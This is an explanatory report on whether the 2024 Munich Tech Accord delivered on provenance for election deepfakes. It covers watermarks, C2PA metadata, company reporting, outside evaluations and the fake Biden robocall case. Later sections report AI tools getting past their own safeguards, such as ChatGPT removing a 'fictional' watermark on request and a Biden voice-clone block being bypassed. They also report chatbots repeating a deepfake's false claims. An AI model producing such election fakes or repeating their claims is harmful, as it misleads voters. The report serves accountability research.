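# Did the 2024 Munich Tech Accord on election deepfakes deliver on provenance?

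## What did the accord promise about provenance?

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections is a voluntary agreement to work against AI-made fakes in that year's elections. Twenty technology companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference. One of its goals was provenance, the practice of marking media so that people can find out where it came from.

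According to the Munich Security Conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024), more than four billion people in over 40 countries were to vote that year, and fakes had already begun to circulate. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) mentions two: audio of a liberal candidate seeming to discuss rigging the vote, released days before Slovakia's election, and robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage voting in the January primary. Congress had passed no law on AI in politics, so American companies were largely governing themselves.

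Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok presented the accord in Munich. Baker McKenzie's legal summary, *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, lists the other twelve signatories: Anthropic, Arm, ElevenLabs, Inflection AI, LinkedIn, McAfee, Nota, Snap, Stability AI, TrendMicro, Truepic and X. Some of these companies make AI generators, some run social platforms, and a few, such as the chip designer Arm and the security firm McAfee, do neither. X was a surprise because Elon Musk had cut its moderation teams sharply. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not sign.

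Seven more companies joined later: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR. They appear in the final list of 27 signatories on the Munich Security Conference's web page *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. Their joining dates are only partly clear. Gen, LG and NetApp had joined by 14 May 2024, when Senator Mark Warner wrote to them about their commitments, according to Akin Gump's *Sen. Warner Sends Letter to Munich Tech Accord Signees* (2024). Intuit and TrueMedia had joined by August, when the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024) listed them among the signatories that had replied.

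### How the techniques work, and how they fail

A provenance signal is information attached to or hidden in a media file that shows where the file came from or how it was made. Signed metadata and watermarks are the two techniques that produce such signals. A classifier does a related job without using a provenance signal.

The best-known form of signed metadata is Content Credentials, which follows an open standard from an industry coalition, the C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). When a program creates or edits an image, it writes a short record of the tool and the changes. It adds a hash, a string of characters computed from the image that changes if even one pixel does, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature against the matching public key. If somebody has tampered with the image or the record,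 the check fails.

Nothing keeps the record attached to the picture. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and a platform also removes the record if it discards metadata when compressing an upload. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, called the C2PA mark "trivially easy to remove in seconds". A missing record is also poor evidence that a picture is fake, since most genuine photographs have none.

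A watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound itself. The generator creates it by shifting pixel values or audio samples by amounts too small for a person to notice, and matching software can detect it statistically. Google's SynthID works roughly this way. Because the pattern runs through the whole file, it can survive cropping and compression that would destroy metadata. Heavy editing weakens it, and running the picture through another AI model may erase it. Platforms also need the right detector, which often belongs to the company that designed the watermark. If a developer releases a model for anyone to run on their own computer, a user with some skill can often remove the watermarking step.

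These weaknesses persisted after 2024. By June 2026, OpenAI was adding both SynthID watermarks and C2PA metadata to the media it generated, but still acknowledged in its guidance that a determined person could remove them (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*).

A classifier is a program that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. Developers train it on large numbers of real and AI-made examples. Its great advantage is that it works without the cooperation of whoever made the fake. But it tends to do worse on poor-quality copies and on generators that were not covered in its training, and it both misses fakes and flags real content. On a big platform, the false alarms become a serious problem. In a hypothetical example, one upload in a thousand is an AI fake, and the classifier catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging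 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 uploads, it would catch 90 fakes and flag 999 genuine posts. If the company put a warning on every flagged post, about eleven in every twelve warnings would be wrong.

### What the companies signed

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) has seven goals: prevention, provenance, detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. Its eight commitments all concern what the signatories called deceptive AI election content, meaning convincing AI-made audio, video or images that fake candidates or officials, or that misinform people about when, where and how to vote.

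The accord's provenance goal is to attach signals that identify the origin of content "where appropriate and technically feasible". The text contains no test for either condition, so each company decides for itself when a signal is appropriate and feasible. That makes the conditions weak, though there are decent reasons for some latitude. A record of who made a video, and with what, could expose a dissident, and in early 2024 the technology for sound lagged well behind the technology for pictures. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) described efforts to identify and label AI-made audio and video as "more nascent" than the labelling of images, which Meta had only just announced.

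The first commitment turns the goal into steps, and here the verbs matter.

Under 1(a) of the accord, companies support the development of technology for identifying realistic AI-made images "and/or" certifying where content comes from. This work "could include" classifiers, watermarks or signed metadata, and the text names C2PA and SynthID as examples. A company can choose any of these, or something else. The clause on identifying AI-made material mentions only images, though the robocall that had caused alarm a few weeks earlier was audio.

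Under 1(b), companies agreed to keep investing in new provenance technology for audio, video and images. The accord doesn't specify how much, so a company that was already spending money on this could comply by continuing to do so.

Item 1(c) comes closest to a promise that signals will exist. It covers audio, video and images that users make with the signatories' models, and it commits companies to "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate". A company could keep that commitment without ever attaching the information. Because the information is machine-readable, a voter looking at a picture would see no sign of it unless another program read it and displayed a notice.

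The platform label depends on commitments 3 and 4, which apply to companies that run platforms. Under commitment 3, these companies seek to detect deceptive AI election content that could pass as real. Their methods "might include" reading the identifiers that AI companies attach, asking uploaders to disclose their use of AI, or giving the public a way to report suspect posts. A platform could therefore ignore provenance signals and rely on user reports. Under commitment 4, the companies seek to "appropriately address" what they detect, which "may include" publishing policies and working to provide context so that viewers know the content is AI-made or altered. O'Brien and Swenson noted at the time that the companies were not committing to ban or remove deepfakes.

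Together, these terms are very easy to meet. A company could have joined the C2PA coalition in 2024, kept its research budget steady, and spent the year building a watermark that it had not released by December. It would have met 1(a), 1(b) and 1(c) without voters seeing any result.

The accord's scope is also narrow. It excludes research models and demos, as well as models mainly for business-to-business uses. The business exclusion could matter a good deal, because a developer may sell access to its model to another firm, whose app then makes the fake. The definition of deceptive content leaves out text, which the Brennan Center criticised because people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation. It also leaves out cheapfakes, deceptive media that people make without AI by cropping, slowing, splicing or miscaptioning, although the signatories acknowledged that these can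 do similar harm. The companies agreed to take their steps "through 2024", so the commitments lasted about ten and a half months from the signing.

### No yardstick

The accord contains no metrics, reporting requirement or outside audit. Commitment 6 concerns transparency, but its examples are publishing policies, giving updates on provenance research and telling the public about other actions, so one blog post could plausibly satisfy it. The Brennan Center considered these gaps the accord's greatest weakness and asked for monthly reports with figures on staff, money and removed content. It also noted that about half of the companies had made much the same promises to the Biden administration the summer before and had since reported too little for anyone to judge the results. When the Brennan Center graded the signatories a year later in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to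 Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it said it had to accept their written claims as truthful.

Other early reactions were warmer, though most came with reservations. Věra Jourová of the European Commission welcomed the industry's steps and said she would insist on full compliance with the law. In Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*, Lisa Gilbert, the advocacy group's executive vice president, was happy to see companies act but said their self-policing was "not enough". O'Brien and Swenson called the accord "largely symbolic" and suggested that its vagueness had probably helped to win over such a varied set of companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the looseness, saying that each company had its own content policies and that nobody was trying to impose "a straitjacket on everybody".

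Clegg had a point, since Arm cannot label a social media post and a stricter text might well have had fewer signatories. But the looser text meant that nobody could later show that a particular company had broken the accord, unless that company had done nothing at all. Even the Brennan Center accepted that robust follow-through could make "a real difference", for instance by making it more likely that somebody would catch a deepfake before it fooled the public.

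### From the generator to the viewer

Provenance can help a voter only if four steps happen in order. The generator must attach a signal to the fake, the signal must survive editing and upload, the platform must read it, and the platform must then show the viewer a label.

If any link fails, the viewer sees an ordinary-looking post. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each link works for 70% of the fakes that made it through the previous one. Then only about 24% of fakes (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) reach viewers with a label. Perfecting one link while the others stay at 70% raises the total only to about 34%. To get 70% of fakes labelled, every link would have to work more than 91% of the time. And if the person making the fake picks a tool that attaches no provenance data, the other three links have no data to pass on.

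The accord covers this chain unevenly. Commitment 1(c) deals with attaching the signal, commitment 3 with reading it and commitment 4 with showing something to the viewer, each with the qualifiers described above. No commitment specifically requires platforms to preserve metadata when users upload files, the step where signed metadata is most likely to be lost. A good classifier lets a platform skip the first three links by judging the content without a signal, but someone still has to add the label.

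There are two fair ways to judge the pledge. The first is by its literal promise of effort, which means asking whether, during 2024, the signatories developed, invested, sought to detect and published in the areas they had named. Both what the companies reported and what they did are relevant to that. The second is by its practical aim, that voters should be able to tell when they are seeing or hearing a fake. Only evidence about what voters saw can show whether that aim was met.

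It seems reasonable to hold the companies to the practical aim as well, provided that failing to reach it isn't counted as a broken promise. The companies could object that they never signed up to that aim, and they did state in the text that no combination of techniques could fully remove the risk. But commitment 4 describes labels making it "clear" that content is AI-made, and the politicians at the launch understood the pledge in much the same way. Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said there that he had heard a willingness to use provenance and watermarking so that electorates "will recognize if there is a deepfake".

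### After 2024

In February 2025, as the accord's term was running out, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* argued for a longer-lasting successor with firmer commitments on transparency. That month, the Munich Security Conference held a roundtable on the accord and its future with 25 people from companies, government, universities and civil society.

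As the 2026 American midterm elections approached, Senator Mark Warner wrote on 16 March to 17 companies, including Midjourney, Canva and Reddit, which had never signed the accord. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) reproduces the letter in full. Warner called voluntary efforts, including the accord, "imperfect", but counted them and a patchwork of state laws among the few meaningful defences available. He asked for specific measures rather than a renewal of the accord, and several would close gaps in the 2024 text. He wanted generator companies to attach content credentials and other signals, including prominent visible watermarks, to *any* media their products create, and to use their licences to require the same of firms that resell their tools. He also wanted platforms to screen uploads for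 signals and use classifiers on media that lack them.

Twenty-four civil rights, voting and other advocacy groups explicitly called for the accord's renewal in an open letter on 17 June 2026. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), they asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections and to publish information on how they carried them out. They also asked for transparency reports, with enforcement figures, before and after the November vote.

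The companies do not appear to have renewed the accord jointly. Bernard, writing a week before the open letter, found individual election statements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but apparently nothing updated from Microsoft. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on members of Congress who wanted stronger safeguards against deceptive AI content. On 21 October, Warner told reporters that he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 technology companies. *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (Belmore, 2026) reported that he accused them of failing to keep their promise to take down or clearly label AI-made election fakes, and quoted him as saying, "They have hugely failed at this." If he had the accord in mind, that promise is stricter than the one the companies signed in Munich, where they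 agreed only to seek to address such fakes, and only until the end of 2024.

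## What did the signatories do, and did the signals reach viewers?

Fourteen of the 27 signatories described their work in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* in September 2024, about two months before the American presidential election. Each account is a few paragraphs long, and each company chose what to include. LG AI Research, for instance, included a chatbot that cites its sources, which it had launched to make LG Group employees more productive.

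### Attaching the signal

The companies that make AI generators had the most to report. OpenAI was adding Content Credentials to every image created or edited with DALL·E 3, its image model at the time. It had also built watermarking into Voice Engine, its custom voice model, and planned to add metadata to videos from Sora. Both models were then available only as small research previews. Google had extended SynthID to more of its tools and from images to text, audio and video. Adobe attached Content Credentials to images from its Firefly models, and Microsoft did the same in Bing Image Creator. Meta put a visible "Imagined with AI" label and an invisible watermark on photorealistic images from its own generator.

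Much of this was under way before the Munich signing. Adobe had co-founded the C2PA coalition in 2021, and Meta had marked its generator's images since launching it in 2023. OpenAI said only that it had started adding metadata to its images "earlier this year". SynthID was already well enough known for the accord to name it as an example. The steps that clearly came after the signing were smaller. OpenAI joined the C2PA's steering committee in May 2024, and Meta joined in September. Adobe released an open-source video player that displays Content Credentials and helped the American party conventions attach them to official campaign material.

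A few companies tied specific changes to the accord. GitHub, where programmers share code, said it had updated its rules in April "in line with" its commitments, and then acted against projects designed to produce abusive synthetic media. LinkedIn said it had begun labelling to further the accord's goals. These statements are some evidence that the accord had an effect, though the companies were writing for the accord's website and had a reason to give it credit.

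Companies that make AI generators also applied provenance signals unevenly. According to the Brennan Center's file of company evaluations, Stability AI added Content Credentials to media that customers made through its online interface, but did not mention other ways of using its models, some of which people can download. Snap put a visible mark on images from its own tools but attached no metadata. Amazon watermarked images from its Titan generator, but its checking tool recognised only Titan's images.

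### Reading the signal and showing a label

The platforms had more left to do. The table lists what they had reported by September 2024, either in the AI Elections Accord update or in replies to Senator Mark Warner.

| Platform | How it learned that a post was AI-made | What it showed viewers |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Content Credentials on images and video; disclosure by the uploader | An AI label |
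| LinkedIn | Content Credentials on images and video | A "Cr" icon, with details on clicking |
| Meta's platforms | Shared industry signals on images; disclosure for realistic video and audio | An "AI info" label, which Meta moved to a menu for AI-edited posts |
| YouTube | Disclosure by the uploader | A label in the description, and a more prominent one on the player for election content |
| Snapchat | Its own mark on images from its own tools | That mark; Snap was still considering whether to read C2PA metadata |
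| X | No reported use of provenance signals | Context notes written by users |

TikTok and LinkedIn made the clearest advance. In May 2024 TikTok began reading Content Credentials on uploads and labelling those that were AI-made, and LinkedIn introduced its Content Credentials icon after the accord. If someone posted an untouched DALL·E 3 image on either platform, the generator's provenance signal should therefore have reached viewers as an automatic notice. On LinkedIn, however, members had to click the icon to find out whether a picture was AI-made, because genuine photographs can carry Content Credentials too.

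Meta began labelling images from other companies' generators in May. In the week of its September report, it moved the "AI info" label into the post's menu for content that it detected had been edited, rather than generated, with AI. A person scrolling past would therefore see no label on a real photograph of a candidate that somebody had edited with AI to change what she was holding. The change is sensible for routine retouching, because photographers use AI tools for it and people would soon learn to ignore warnings if every retouched picture carried a prominent one. Meta had told Warner that it would use a more prominent label for high-risk content. That might have flagged some deceptive edits, but somebody at Meta would first have had to recognise the post as high-risk.

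Google had one of the best-known watermarks and a seat on the C2PA's steering committee, yet it was still "actively exploring" how to use Content Credentials in YouTube, Search and its advertising business. The YouTube labels it reported relied on creators disclosing that they had used AI, and Meta relied on the same kind of disclosure for realistic video and sound. Disclosure works well enough for people who want to follow the rules, and TikTok said that more than 37 million creators had used its labelling tool. But people trying to deceive voters are the least likely to disclose that they used AI.

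The September updates include many figures, but none measures whether the signals reached viewers. Adobe reported more than 3,300 members in an initiative that promotes provenance. Microsoft reported over 150 training sessions in 23 countries and public awareness campaigns that had reached more than 350 million people outside the United States. No company reported how many deceptive election posts carried a signal, how many kept it after upload, or how many received a label.

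TikTok later told the Brennan Center that in the third quarter of 2024, it found over 97% of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules before any user reported them. The percentage covers only removed videos, so it would stay just as high if TikTok had missed thousands of fakes that nobody reported.

### Two attempts to check

Senator Mark Warner had tried to get firmer answers. His office's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024) reproduces the letter he sent to 26 signatories on 14 May, with nine questions and a deadline ten days later. In the first question, he asked what each company was doing to attach provenance signals to media from its products, whether its licences required the same of firms that built on those products, and whether it labelled AI-made content it distributed. He also wrote that people would ultimately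 judge the accord by the "efficacy – and durability" of what the companies did.

Warner's verdict in August was mixed, according to Barnabi (2024), *Warner disappointed with tech companies over AI misuse in election*. He saw promise in the companies' work on standards and information-sharing and credited them with clear policies against misuse, but he found much less detail on how they enforced those policies or what resources they devoted to it. Few AI companies offered victims of impersonation a clear way to report it and get a remedy. With under 100 days left before the election, he was most worried that the industry had no robust, standard way for companies to share information about harmful fakes.

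The fullest assessment, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), draws on three rounds of reporting: the replies to Warner, the September updates, and answers to the Center's own request in December 2024. Its researchers found that 85% of companies had given Warner some information. That matches 22 of the 26 he wrote to, counting ElevenLabs, which replied on 8 August, and LinkedIn and GitHub, whose parent company, Microsoft, answered for them. Only 12 of the 27 signatories answered the Center's request. The researchers also wrote that less than half had filed a September update, although 14 of the 27 had.

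Across the three rounds, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Six responded every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

For each commitment, the researchers rated a company's account of its actions as "met", "partially met" or "not met", or marked the commitment as not applicable. To get "met", a company had to report specific actions covering most of the examples in the accord. A company that named a broad initiative without details got "partially met". The final score was the company's best rating from any of the three rounds.

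On the first commitment, which covers provenance technology, the scores in the Brennan Center's evaluation file come to the following:

| Final score | Companies |
|---|---|
| Met (11) | Adobe, Amazon, Arm, ElevenLabs, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, Truepic |
| Partially met (8) | Anthropic, IBM, Inflection, LG AI Research, Nota, Snap, Stability AI, TrueMedia |
| Not met (5) | GitHub, Intuit, NetApp, X, Zefr |
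| Not applicable (3) | Gen, McAfee, Trend Micro |

Of the 24 companies the commitment applied to, 11 earned full marks, including most of the best-known ones. Google and OpenAI were the only signatories to score "met" on all eight commitments.

These grades measure reporting much better than they measure action. According to the Brennan Center's account of its method, 65.5% of its "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report in a given round. The rest came from reports that left a commitment out. A company could have done excellent work and still been rated "not met" because it didn't report that work. Zefr, for example, had no chance to answer Warner because his office did not contact it.

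The grades could also be too generous. Amazon's reply to Warner earned only "partially met" on provenance technology. Its final score rose to "met" after Schrantz (2025), in an email for Amazon on 28 January, described invisible watermarks in the company's new Nova image and video models and C2PA metadata in the image model. The email came four weeks after the accord's term had ended and concerned models that Amazon had "recently announced". It is good evidence that Amazon was still investing in provenance, but it does little to show that voters benefited in 2024.

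X reported nothing on provenance technology and failed that commitment, but it scored "met" for addressing deceptive content because it described a policy against misleading synthetic media. In July 2024 Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a video there that used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then the vice president. X's handling of that video could not have affected its grade, because the researchers used no outside evidence to check whether companies followed their own policies.

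### More signals by 2026, but few readers

By the 2026 midterms, generators were marking their output more consistently. Bernard found that Google was applying its SynthID watermark to all its generative products, and that its chatbot, Gemini, could identify the watermark in images, video and audio. OpenAI's decision to use SynthID alongside Content Credentials was a step forward, because a watermark is more useful to platforms that check for it when rival companies adopt it. OpenAI also released a tool for checking whether an image carries either signal, and offered to help social media companies read them.

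Other signatories disclosed less. Meta said it used C2PA data to identify AI-made posts and labelled AI use in advertising, but its election statement did not mention safeguards for its own AI models. Microsoft appeared to have issued no update. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that companies had not recently reported on their promises.

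By then, some measures the accord had left voluntary were becoming law. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, from 2 August 2026 the state required large generators to put machine-detectable disclosures in their output and to offer the public a free detection tool. New European Union rules took effect on the same day.

Early results for the detection tools were poor. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test of 13 companies that the publication ran with WITNESS, a human rights group. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, ElevenLabs and TikTok, all signatories of the accord. Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that correctly identified all the images from its own generator. A company's own images should be easy to detect, since it controls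 both the mark and the software that looks for it.

Norden pointed out that California's law does not require companies to make their marks readable by anyone else's software. Even if every detector worked perfectly, a voter suspicious of a picture might have to try one company's detector after another, and most people will not do that for something they see while scrolling. Detectors are therefore a poor substitute for a platform label, which spares voters the trouble.

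Many people will ask a chatbot instead. The Brennan Center tested how well that works from February to August 2026. The researchers had AI tools produce fake evidence of election fraud, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. They then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. According to Norden, some invented stories about the real events that the pictures supposedly showed.

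A chatbot cannot recognise its own work unless its developer has connected it to software that reads metadata or watermarks. Without that software, it has to judge by appearances, much as a person would. When the researchers tried again after 2 August, only Gemini checked the metadata, and its answers improved. It also gave more cautious answers, telling users that the metadata was only one piece of evidence. Ahmed reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) that a further check in the autumn found little progress elsewhere, with most chatbots still not looking for the required labels.

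In a trial by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, most of the models asked about an AI-generated image of a damaged aircraft window wrongly said that it was real. A more serious case arose on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, when a video falsely accusing the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct appeared online. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as Russia-linked and probably AI-generated, and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft, both signatories to the accord, repeated the video's false claims.

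### Refusing to make the fake

Signals often go unread, so generators' safeguards against making election fakes matter more. Every tool in the Brennan Center's main study produced convincing false content, and some safeguards were easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a "fictional" watermark, which a faster version then removed on request. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back.

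The researchers repeated their tests on six image generators in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company showed real safety improvements. That company was apparently OpenAI, since Ahmed said ChatGPT now answered election fraud prompts with cartoons and had closed the gap between its fast and slow versions. Meta AI, by contrast, produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, so viewers had to rely on software that could read invisible signals such as SynthID.

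OpenAI's improvement may also be narrow. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported in late October that the company's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts mostly concerned ballots, voting rules and official documents, so a safeguard built around election fraud could do well on them and still fail NewsGuard's test.

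## Would provenance signals have stopped the fake Biden robocall?

The provenance signals in the accord would almost certainly not have stopped the fake Biden robocall. A phone call transmits sound rather than a file, so it cannot carry the audio file's metadata, and a watermark helps only if someone checks the call for one. The companies that carried the calls never signed the accord. Many of the calls carried another kind of provenance signal, a signed caller ID, but the phone company that signed it had vouched for a number the caller had no right to use.

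The calls went out 26 days before the Munich announcement, so they cannot count as a breach of the accord. They are still a fair test of its measures because the robocall was one of the fakes causing alarm when the companies signed.

### An hour of calls on a Sunday evening

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the robocall. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any part in the scheme, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

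The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, reconstructed what Kramer did from emails, call records and an interview with him. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he contacted Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, on Friday 19 January 2024. He wanted about 25,000 calls made on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, who made the audio with ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150.

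That acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician. He later said the fake took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to make (Tuquero, 2024, *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*).

In the recording, Biden's voice dismissed a supposed Republican plot as "malarkey", one of his favourite words, and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". Voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in November. Kramer also had the calls spoofed so that recipients' phones displayed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden because he was not on the ballot. Kramer found the number in public campaign finance records, and he told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local call.

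Voice Broadcasting added a closing line that told listeners to ring the same number if they wanted no more calls. The former chair's phone began ringing at about 6:17 p.m. on Sunday 21 January, and by 7:12 p.m. Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls. The former chair reported the calls to the state attorney general the next morning, and the White House press secretary confirmed that day that the recording was fake. Voters who followed the news therefore had a warning before Tuesday's primary that didn't depend on a watermark.

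### How investigators traced it

Phone companies keep records of who handed them a call, and a false number on the recipient's screen does not erase those records. The calls could therefore be traced, although Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could do so because he had spoofed them. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces suspected illegal calls under federal law, followed some of the calls back to Lingo Telecom, which had put them onto the public phone network. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation. Life, which shared owners with Voice Broadcasting, answered a subpoena on 7 February by identifying Voice Broadcasting as the user of its equipment and Kramer as the client.

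Investigators therefore seem to have had Kramer's name about two weeks before the public did. NBC News published Carpenter's account on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. Further subpoenas produced the emails and payment records.

Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, tried to identify the software that had made the voice. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, by its chief executive (Balasubramaniyan, 2024), describes the method. Pindrop removed silence and noise from the 39-second recording, reduced the audio to telephone quality and split it into 155 quarter-second segments. Software then converted the sound into a "fakeprint", a mathematical summary of the traces that speech generators leave, and compared it with data from 122 speech engines. Pindrop found a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs or a system with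 similar components. Pindrop had a product to promote, but Carpenter's account later supported the finding.

Pindrop published its analysis on 25 January, two days after the primary. The analysis helped identify the tool, while phone records led to the man who had ordered the calls.

### A valid signature on a false number

American phone companies have had to authenticate caller ID on their internet-based networks since June 2021, with some exceptions. The system, called STIR/SHAKEN, is similar in principle to Content Credentials. The company that puts a call onto the network uses a cryptographic key to sign a statement about the caller. The statement travels with the call, and the recipient's phone company can check the signature before deciding whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

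Each statement includes a grade. An "A" means the signing company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number. A "B" means it knows the customer but has not verified that link, and a "C" means it has no relationship with whoever started the call.

Lingo's records initially showed 3,978 of the robocalls, and it had given all of them an "A", according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). Lingo first blamed a switch that had signed the calls "inadvertently", then said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page tick-box form from July 2021, in which Life promised to identify its customers and to have a verified link with the numbers they used. Nobody at Lingo had checked this number. Shortly before the FCC published its notice, Lingo raised its count to 13,235 calls, more than Life had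 reported for the whole campaign, and the FCC had no time to verify it.

The FCC concluded that the "A" grades had made other phone companies less likely to block or flag the calls. Commissioner Nathan Simington agreed to the proposed penalty but thought that Lingo had "probably complied with industry standards" (*Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, 2024). He argued that the FCC had left those standards to the industry and had never set a clear rule on how thoroughly a company must check its customers.

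If Simington was right, the problem for provenance is worse than one careless company. The cryptography correctly showed that Lingo had vouched for the number, but it could not show that Lingo had any good reason to. Content Credentials have the same limit, because a statement can be validly signed and still be false.

Under the FCC's definitions, the calls should have been graded "B". That might have led some phone companies to treat them with more suspicion, though a "B" does not require anyone to block a call. Caller ID authentication also does not show whether a voice is real. If Kramer had used his own number, Lingo could have verified it, correctly graded the calls "A" and delivered the same fake audio of Biden.

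### The accord's four steps on a phone line

A provenance signal could have warned New Hampshire voters only if ElevenLabs had attached one to Carpenter's audio. In its September 2024 report to the AI Elections Accord, the company cited its membership of the C2PA coalition and called metadata and watermarks "essential", but did not say that its own audio carried either.

If the recording had carried both provenance metadata and an audio watermark, the metadata could have lasted as far as Voice Broadcasting, because Kramer sent the recording there as an email attachment. That would have been the best chance to catch the fake with a file-based signal, but it depended on Carpenter and Kramer leaving the metadata intact and on Voice Broadcasting checking for it. The metadata would have been lost once Voice Broadcasting's equipment played the recording over a phone line. The watermark might have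 survived, but only if it could withstand the loss of detail on an ordinary phone call.

A watermark in the audio would have helped only if someone had checked for it. No major phone carrier signed the accord, and its commitments on detecting and labelling fakes apply to companies that run online platforms, so even a perfect watermark would have gone unread. A carrier that did find one would also have needed a way to warn the person answering, such as an on-screen alert or a spoken notice. A visual label would be little use on a traditional landline or for a message left on an answering machine.

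Calls can in principle be checked on the line. Pindrop's *Catching the next Biden deepfake robocall* announced a partnership with YouMail, which monitors calls across the major American carriers, to look for cloned political voices. Pindrop says this took seven months of joint work after the New Hampshire calls. The monitoring relies on a classifier rather than a provenance signal.

### What ElevenLabs could have prevented

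Most of the safeguards that ElevenLabs reported under the accord help only after a fake is in circulation. Its public classifier for checking whether a recording came from its tools had been available since 2023. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) report in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* that when reporters ran the attorney general's copy of the robocall through the classifier, it gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. It gave 84% for the version that Pindrop had cleaned up.

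An ElevenLabs moderator explained in a public forum that the classifier could not detect the company's audio without the raw file, and voters had only a phone call. Tuquero repeated the test in March, a month after the accord, and again got 2%, with the verdict "very unlikely". A voter who had recorded the call and uploaded it to ElevenLabs' site would have been falsely reassured. Of the three other free detectors Tuquero tried, one labeled the voice "likely human", one returned an error, and one, from the University at Buffalo, put the likelihood of AI at 69.7%.

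Tracing audio back to an account worked better. ElevenLabs already required a credit card for voice cloning in January 2024, and it suspended the account behind the fake within days, according to a person who spoke to Murphy and colleagues. The prospect of being traced may deter some people but did not deter Carpenter, although Kramer later said Carpenter had not known how the recording would be used.

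Only a block on cloning Biden's voice could have prevented the call at its source. ElevenLabs introduced such a block, called "no-go voices", after the robocall. The company said it was meant to stop users from imitating candidates for president or prime minister, starting with those in the United States and Britain. The block serves the accord's goal of prevention rather than provenance. Even without an accord, the embarrassment of the robocall would have been reason enough to build it.

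The block partly worked. For *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran 40 tests on each of six voice-cloning tools that spring. Only ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians tested, including Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. It still produced 14 convincing clips of European Union politicians, Global News reported. Reporters also found a way around the block on Biden, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*. ElevenLabs says in *An update on our preparation for elections* that it later extended the block to hundreds of political figures and celebrities.

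Even if ElevenLabs had blocked Carpenter, he might have used a competitor instead. Speechify and PlayHT produced convincing clones in all 40 of their tests, and none of the five companies in the study besides ElevenLabs had signed the accord.

### Fines, an acquittal and an unpaid judgment

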